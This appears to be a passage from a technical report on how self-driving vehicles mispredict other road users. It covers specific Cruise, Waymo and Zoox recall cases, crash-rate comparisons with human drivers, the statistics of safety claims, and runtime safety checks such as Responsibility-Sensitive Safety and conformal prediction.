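On 23 March 2023 an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco ahead of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus, at about 10 mph according to The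 Robot Report. Autoblog (2023) reported no injuries and moderate damage to the front of the car.

Cruise's software relied on an out-of-date history, which is almost the reverse of the fault in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a history it needed. Neither approach is right in every case. A vehicle has to keep track of a cyclist who passes behind a van, but its confidence about where he is should decrease the longer he stays out of sight. Cruise's software also had better evidence available, since the rear section was directly in front of the car and slowing down.

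A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault. Cruise released a fix two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise says in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault caused no other collisions. The fault appeared only if the software detected both sections of the bus, then completely lost sight of the front one, and the bus slowed down near the car within a few seconds. Most test drives behind an articulated bus would not include that sequence.

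### Waymo and the towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle coming up behind in that lane touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle made contact with the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

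Waymo says its software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move, but does not say what the software predicted instead. Vehicles that are at an angle to their lane are usually turning or changing lanes, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would move out of the way.

Waymo began installing an update on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It considered the situation exceptionally rare and the risk low, but decided to file a recall after discussing the contacts with NHTSA several times.

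### Zoox and the creeping car

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon company, was approaching a car in Las Vegas that was edging out of a driveway at a right angle to the road. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that in such a situation the robotaxi's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time if the car stopped.

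David Shepardson of Reuters reported the company's account of the crash. The robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would move forward. Instead, the car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Nobody was hurt.

Steering right would probably have taken the robotaxi safely behind the car if the car had kept going, but the car stopped, so steering right brought the robotaxi closer to it. The forecast therefore both delayed the braking and led the robotaxi to choose a path that was safe only if the forecast was right.

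A simple calculation shows how overconfidence can produce such a choice. Suppose that braking firmly in the lane costs 5 units of discomfort and delay, whatever the other car does. Slowing gently and passing behind it costs 1 unit if the car keeps going, but 100 if it stops, because the two collide. If $p$ is the probability that it keeps going, passing behind has an expected cost of

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times100=100-99p .$$

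This is lower than 5 only if $p$ is above about 96%. If the forecaster gives 99%, the vehicle steers behind the car, at an apparent expected penalty of about 2. If the true figure is 70%, the expected penalty is 30.7, and the vehicle should have braked. In both forecasts the car will probably keep going, so a test that checks only the most likely path would not distinguish them. Zoox did not publish the probabilities its software produced.

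The driver also seems to have stopped because of the robotaxi, since Zoox reported that he was yielding to it. A good forecast therefore had to include how drivers respond to an approaching vehicle. The filing does not indicate whether the forecaster accounted for the robotaxi's own movements.

Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. One likely reason is that a slower vehicle has time to correct its mistake. With the delay and braking assumed at the start of the report, a vehicle needs about 44 m to stop from 45 mph but only 16 m from 25 mph. At the lower speed, it can wrongly predict that the other car will pull out, detect that the car has stopped, and still brake in time. The same wrong forecast may also have occurred on slower roads without causing a crash.

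Zoox responded in several steps over nine days:

- On 8 April it stopped driverless operation everywhere.
- On 10 April, after simulating the problem, it resumed driving in areas where the speed limit kept its vehicles below 40 mph. It continued to exclude faster routes in Las Vegas.
- On 11 April it confirmed the cause, changed the software, and began testing the new version in simulation and on vehicles with drivers.
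- On 15 April the update passed the company's safety clearance process.
- On 16 and 17 April it installed the update on all its vehicles on public roads and resumed full operation.

The recall covered 270 vehicles, including ordinary cars that Zoox had converted for testing with a driver, although some news reports described all of them as driverless. Zoox did not explain in the filing what the update changed. It relied heavily on simulation to test the update in four days, so the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers creep out of driveways. A few days of driving with the new software would have produced few, if any, natural encounters of exactly this kind.

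### Zoox's earlier recall for hard braking

A year before the 2025 Las Vegas crash, Zoox vehicles had made the opposite mistake, braking hard when they didn't need to. Zoox's chronology for the hard-braking recall describes two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle.

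Shepardson reported that both motorcyclists were injured. If the software in San Francisco braked because it predicted a collision with the motorcycle, the braking helped cause that collision.

Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. Zoox updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November. In March 2025 it agreed to file a recall "in light of NHTSA's position". The agency closed its investigation of 258 vehicles in April, the same month as the crash with the creeping car.

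The software in the later recall went into use on 1 August 2024, two days after the update to reduce unnecessary hard braking had reached the test cars. The dates do not show that the update caused the later fault. But fewer false alarms usually mean more missed hazards, so a developer who fixes either problem has to test for both.

Cruise had a similar problem with hard braking. It reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that changes to perception, prediction and planning had greatly reduced unexpected braking when other road users were following closely. Because Cruise changed all three, the filing does not show how much of the problem came from wrong forecasts.

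### Rare shapes, common movements and shared software

Three of the five crashes with a late or misplaced response involved something that looked or moved unusually: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, a bus that bent until its rear half hid its front half, and a pickup travelling backwards at an angle. These three crashes fit Koopman's argument about rare combinations of ordinary things.

Rarity does not explain the wrong forecast for the creeping car. Cars edge out of driveways every day and often stop, so Zoox could have collected many examples. The forecaster apparently assigned too high a probability, which can happen even in familiar situations. Cruise's left turn was between rare and familiar. Drivers often ignore lane markings, but they less often drive at 40 mph in a right-turn lane.

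Uber's software kept changing its forecast and never predicted the woman's path correctly. In both Cruise crashes and the Zoox crash, the vehicle instead relied on a single expectation that was wrong, though its forecaster may have produced other paths too. Cruise's software, for example, may have predicted that the oncoming car could go straight but given that path too little weight. A planner can also ignore a path that the forecaster included.

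The recalls show how a fault spreads through a fleet. For each one, the table gives the number of vehicles that had the affected software, how long the software had been in use before the crash, and how long the company took to update every vehicle.

| Recall | Vehicles | Days in use before the crash | Days from crash to full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 21 | 33 |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 70 | 2 |
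| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | up to 634 | 32 |
| Zoox, creeping car | 270 | 250 | 9 |

Each company estimated that 100% of these vehicles had the defect. The 634-day figure is a maximum because Waymo gives the dates of the affected software but not when the fault entered it.

The two Waymo vehicles that hit the pickup ran the same software, so once one had hit it, the next to approach in the same way was likely to hit it too. If two human drivers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it, the chance that both would do so would be one in a million. But shared software also lets the company correct the fault in every vehicle at once, whereas human drivers do not all learn from one driver's crash.

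A large fleet also encounters rare situations sooner. NHTSA used this reasoning in October 2025 after a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus. In its notice opening the investigation, the agency said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably already happened.

### Failures to recognise a situation or follow a rule

Waymo's most recent recalls mostly concern mistakes other than wrong forecasts. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The mistake was in how the vehicle responded to the water, and no forecast of another road user was involved. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

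As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles drive in weather that could flood faster roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required the company to describe it in an amended report.

Waymo's construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Between 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A forecast could have contributed if one of those hazards was a vehicle that the software expected to move into the Waymo's path, but Waymo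 does not say so. The company suspended freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

The school-bus recall is harder to classify. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped correctly but then drove on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the vehicles had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With that change, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting vehicle was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle moved off to clear the way.

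Wrong predictions of intent therefore seem to have played a part. But the vehicle should have stayed stopped whatever the bus driver intended, because the signals were still on. Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way for another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying stopped. This should keep the vehicle stopped even if the software still predicts the driver's intention wrongly. The company installed the update on 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions.

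Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses after the update, and at least one case had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March, describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for a bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The vehicle asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past with the stop arms still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle had been uncertain enough to ask for help, which Koopman considers essential in unfamiliar situations.

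On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" to investigate whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the known incidents happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to know what caused the later incidents. If many of them resemble the one in Austin, better forecasts would not have prevented them.

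NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. In its opening notice, NHTSA asks whether the vehicle was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. This question involves a broader kind of anticipation than usual forecasting, which predicts paths for people the sensors have already detected. A careful driver near a school also slows down for children who have not yet come into view.

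Cruise's November 2023 recall doesn't belong in this group either. NHTSA had been investigating how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians, but Cruise said the recall concerned what its software did after a collision.

### Gaps in the filings

The four recall reports on wrong forecasts don't specify whether a neural network or hand-written rules produced the forecast. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Cruise and Waymo left empty and Zoox used to describe the error again. The reports therefore show that vehicles acted on wrong forecasts, but not that learning from past driving caused the errors. The wrong forecast for the towed pickup could have come from a lack of similar examples in the driving logs, or from a formula that assumes vehicles move in the direction they face.

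The amount of technical detail varies with who investigated. Uber gave the NTSB a full playback of the sensor data, and the agency's timeline shows each change in the forecast. Zoox did not publish enough about its crash for anyone to reconstruct the forecast probabilities. The companies themselves concluded that a fault would not recur after an update.

These cases also cannot show how often forecasts are wrong, because the public usually learns of a forecasting error only if it leads to a collision or makes the vehicle break a rule. The cases leave out the many errors that other drivers compensate for or that the vehicle corrects in time, as well as the crashes that good forecasts prevented.

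Cruise reported a single crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one event, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in five million. The crash count excludes left turns that went wrong in other ways.

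## Crash statistics of vehicles on public roads

Investigations explain individual crashes, but to measure how often automated vehicles crash, researchers divide a whole fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven. Waymo has by far the largest public record. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and on city streets they had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. There is much less evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers.

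### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that companies operating automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the areas where it operates (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta). The comparison covers only surface streets and includes crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the ranges do not account for uncertainty in the human rate.

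| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The human figure for all injuries is corrected for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction.

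The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle. If the vehicle brakes for a false alarm and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo leaves that crash out. Police records count human drivers' crashes the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it can miss harm that false alarms cause to others.

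Waymo's researchers have also published a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks. Waymo did the analysis itself, although peer review provides a check on the method.

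### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has made a more independent comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas. They used the companies' crash reports to NHTSA but got the driverless mileage from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and the researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

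In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped underside. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver. Those vehicles had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

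The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. They checked them against signs of police involvement in the reports. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no".

The study includes only 64 crashes, so its results for particular types of crash are uncertain. Three involved cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The study therefore cannot show whether Waymo's vehicles were safer or more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's larger and more recent count has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

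### Choosing the human drivers to compare with

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its benchmark to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. The IIHS figure also covers a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

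Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the reported reduction larger. A deliberately harsh comparison would set all of Waymo's reported injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, against the 1.49 per million in IIHS's police records for human drivers across all four areas. Waymo's rate would still be 55% lower.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, and both include drunk and distracted drivers in the human figures. Including those drivers is right for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but it means the comparisons don't show whether robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person.

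Waymo's vehicles are also newer than most. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims for injuries over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

Empty vehicles have a larger effect on injury counts. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles that crashed had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving these empty vehicles, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied vehicles. Empty vehicles cannot explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether a robotaxi has passengers, fell by a similar proportion.

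### How many miles a claim needs

A fleet can drive a long way without a death and still be no safer than human drivers. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

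US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. A fleet must drive $3/(1.2\times10^{-8})$, or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles.

A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 250 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, and one death raises that distance to about 395 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 4.5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it was safer at all. Injury crashes are more common, so they can be studied over shorter distances. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with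 none would need only about 800,000 miles.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate on the same kinds of road, about 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none.

Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but it does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Any fatal crashes would be among the three in the table's top row. The upper limit would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were.

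### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is shorter and harder to check. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles in Austin between the launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026, while employees still rode along to supervise. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, estimated that this was nearly four times the human crash rate (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). According to Fortune (2026), that human rate came from Tesla's own figures.

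That comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because companies report minor contacts that human drivers often do not. If only a quarter of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, the fleet had one such crash per 230,000 miles, compared with the IIHS figure of one per 287,000 miles for human drivers in Austin. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Tesla's later figures are better, but they all come from the company. In July 2026 its head of AI claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By 18 October the total had reached 3.1 million miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report, which claims that its robotaxis injured nobody and compares this with Tesla's estimates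 for human drivers. The same statistical method gives an upper limit for each outcome.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Tesla's count | 95% upper limit, relative to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 33% |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 73% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 580% |

Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a case in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and one person went to hospital. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human estimate also leaves out such crashes, in which case the injury result would be strong evidence. The pedestrian and cyclist result shows almost nothing, since human drivers would probably have had no such collisions over that distance either.

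Crash statistics also depend on the type of driving. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) cites Electrek's observation that driverless Tesla rides are mainly at low speeds in limited areas and avoid highways. In 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA is looking into reports of speeding near schools, none of which involved a collision.

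Tesla later claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this figure included supervised driving. If the figure did include it, it cannot be used as $n$ in a calculation about driverless safety, because supervisors may have prevented some crashes.

### Using prior confidence to reduce the miles

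The 250-million-mile requirement does not account for anything engineers know about a system before it drives. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge and assumes as little as possible beyond it. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

In a simple version, engineers start with a justified probability $\theta$ that the system has no fault capable of causing a death. They make the worst assumption about the remaining probability, which is that the death rate is just above the limit $\lambda_0$ they want to rule out. Among unacceptable rates, this is the one most likely to produce a clean record by luck. After $n$ miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

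$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda_0 n}}.$$

Setting this to 95% gives the required distance, $n=\frac{1}{\lambda_0}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$. With the human death rate as the limit, the results are:

| Prior confidence that there is no such fault | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 428 million |
| 50% | 245 million |
| 80% | 130 million |
| 90% | 62 million |

The formula requires no driving if prior confidence is already 95%, so a developer could avoid testing by claiming that much at the start. An exaggerated prior also makes the result wrong. If engineers claim 90% when they can justify only 50%, they will stop after 62 million miles believing that they have reached 95% confidence, but the true figure will be 68%.

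Even a vehicle with perfect software would be involved in some deaths caused by other people, so the claim has to be about deaths caused by the vehicle's own faults. A single death caused by such a fault would disprove the assumption that none exist, and the calculation would have to be redone without that assumption.

The prior must therefore rest on evidence other than the miles already in the calculation. For conventional critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby require a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them, and evidence that engineers implemented the design correctly. They argue that machine learning is too opaque to support this kind of confidence. A low average error on recorded traffic would not justify a 90% prior that a forecaster has no dangerous fault, because the forecaster could still make serious errors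 in rare situations.

### New software, cities and roads

Waymo drove its 170 million miles with many versions of its software. Its vehicles were driving over 4 million miles a week when it published the results for those miles, and a version used for six weeks at that rate would cover 24 million miles. Even if no one died in that distance, the 95% upper limit on that version's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. To claim a lower limit, Waymo has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones, but an update can introduce a fault, as one did before Cruise's collision with the articulated bus.

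Injury crashes allow a faster check on whether an update has made the vehicles less safe. Over the 24 million miles that Waymo's fleet drives in six weeks, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes, and the fleet, at its usual rate, would have about 16. If an update doubled the fleet's rate, Waymo would probably notice within the six weeks.

Waymo's results have changed little as its fleet has grown. At 170 million miles, it reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Its latest figures are 95% and 82%. However, more than 60% of the miles in the latest figures were also in the earlier ones, so a recent deterioration would have only a weak effect on the totals. The IIHS researchers calculated Waymo's crash rate separately for each year. It was 1.75 per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, but there were too few crashes to establish an improvement.

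New cities provide a more independent test. In Austin, the IIHS study included only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, it reported a reduction of 86% after 5.4 million miles and 87% after 8.6 million. These results make it less likely that the software depends on the details of its first cities. However, none of the five areas gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence of how the software would perform in a Minnesota winter.

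The lack of freeway data is a larger gap, since neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study covers freeways. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes occurred on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Higher speeds leave less room to correct a wrong forecast, as in Zoox's crash with the creeping car. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a vehicle needs about 85 m to stop from 65 mph.

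Independent researchers may also struggle to monitor crashes as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, and they consider it unsustainable to read every crash description by hand. Their method fails when a company keeps the descriptions confidential, as Tesla did for four Cybercab crashes during supervised tests.

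### How people behave around robotaxis

If people act differently around robotaxis, logs of ordinary traffic become less representative of the traffic robotaxis meet, but there is limited direct evidence on whether they do. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and recorded how people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle responded to a car that appeared to have no driver. The 67 participants mostly managed the encounters smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This suggests that people do not need to see a driver in order to cross. But the encounters were brief and the car was new to people, so the study could not show whether they take more risks once they learn that robotaxis usually stop.

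Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) used Waymo's public recordings to compare how people follow automated and ordinary cars. Drivers behind Waymo's vehicles kept shorter time gaps and varied their speed less. They may have been responding to the vehicles' smoother driving rather than to knowing that a computer was in control. Either way, a forecaster trained only on people following other people would overestimate the time gap behind an automated car. If drivers keep adapting, the developer faces the feedback described under performative prediction.

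In the IIHS study, Waymo's vehicles rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles at a rate only 40% below the rate for human-driven vehicles, and the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. Following drivers may misjudge when a robotaxi will slow down, or the robotaxi may brake unexpectedly. The crash counts fit both explanations, and ordinary inattention by the drivers behind would produce the same pattern.

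### Crash rates and forecasting errors

Crash rates measure the whole vehicle, including its sensors, brakes and driving style, and the help it gets from remote assistants and other road users. Some of Waymo's advantage over human drivers would remain even with mediocre forecasts, because some people crash after drinking, while looking at a phone or while deliberately speeding. The large reduction in intersection crashes is encouraging because drivers must anticipate crossing traffic, but obeying red lights and waiting for large gaps also prevent these crashes.

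The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. They categorized crashes by who hit whom and how, so their categories do not identify which of the 10 began with a wrong forecast. A good safety record shows either that dangerous forecasting errors are rare or that something usually keeps them from causing crashes, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

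Two fleets with the same crash rate can make dangerous forecasting errors at different rates, and this difference matters when conditions change. One fleet might make such an error every 1,000 miles but avoid a crash in 999 of 1,000 cases, because it brakes or another driver makes room. Another might make one only every 100,000 miles but avoid a crash in nine of ten cases. Both would crash once per million miles. If both moved to faster roads, where each could avoid a crash in only nine of ten cases, the second fleet's crash rate would stay the same, but the first would crash every 10,000 miles.

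## Runtime checks and safety cases

Crash statistics do not show how often wrong forecasts nearly cause crashes, so developers also try to keep wrong forecasts from doing harm. They can plan using fixed limits on what other road users might do, add a measured margin of error to each forecast, or make the vehicle more cautious when a situation looks unfamiliar. All of these protections depend on assumptions, and engineers disagree about whether the safety argument should rely on them or whether developers can show that the learned parts are safe in themselves.

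### Fixed limits on other drivers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of driving rules, needs no forecast of the car in front. It assumes only that this car will not brake harder than a stated limit. As explained earlier, the smallest safe gap is the distance that the rear car covers while responding and then braking, minus the braking distance of the front car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. The gap is then

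$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40 \text{ m}.$$

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap shrinks to about 13 m. But the car must then brake that hard whenever the gap falls below this distance and stays there, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, acknowledges that the required responses can be quite harsh.

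Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car respects the braking limit and does not reverse. The proof starts from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, the rear car brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, without a collision in either case. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment. The car can do this calculation for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, so the computation stays manageable in dense traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves versions of the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

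The guarantee fails if the other driver violates the assumption. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, so the 40 m gap is 5 m too short. A rear car braking at only the required minimum of 4 m/s² would hit it at about 14 mph. In practice the rear car could probably brake harder, which would give it some room for error.

For oncoming traffic, the rule needs the stronger assumption that both drivers will brake. If each car is travelling at 20 m/s, the one in its correct lane brakes at 4 m/s² and the one on the wrong side brakes at 8 m/s², a safe gap is about 103 m. If the driver on the wrong side has fallen asleep, the other car can be hit even if it stops in time.

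### Reachable sets

A planner can also calculate another road user's reachable set, which is every position that user could reach within stated limits on speed, acceleration and steering. The planner accepts a path only if the vehicle stays outside this set at every moment, so it does not need to predict which movement is most likely.

The sets grow quickly. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere along a 5.5 m stretch after one second, and anywhere along a 44 m stretch after three. A planner that kept clear of such large sets for its whole route would often be unable to move in traffic.

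One way around this is to apply the sets only to an emergency path. The vehicle can follow an ordinary forecast for the next moment if it also has a stopping path that avoids every reachable position. If it cannot find a new stopping path at the next planning step, it follows the last one it checked. This limits the damage a wrong forecast can do, but it does not help in the middle of a merge, where the vehicle has no fail-safe path. Developers can also shrink the sets by assuming that others obey traffic law, but the check then does not protect against a driver coming the wrong way.

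### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction surrounds a forecast with a region based on the forecaster's past errors. Suppose a developer has 99 recordings that the forecaster did not use in training. For each one, the developer measures the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, then sorts the 99 distances. If the 95th smallest is 1.8 m, the planner keeps the vehicle at least 1.8 m (plus room for the vehicles themselves) from each predicted position.

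If the next case comes from the same source as the 99 recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error, so the region contains the road user's whole path with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for $N$ past errors and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the developer uses the error with rank

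$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts from this rule. The rule works even when the forecaster is inaccurate, because a poor forecaster gets a larger region.

The rule needs a lot of data to cover rare failures. With 99 past errors, it can support a claim of at most 99%, and only by using the largest of those errors. A miss rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 past errors.

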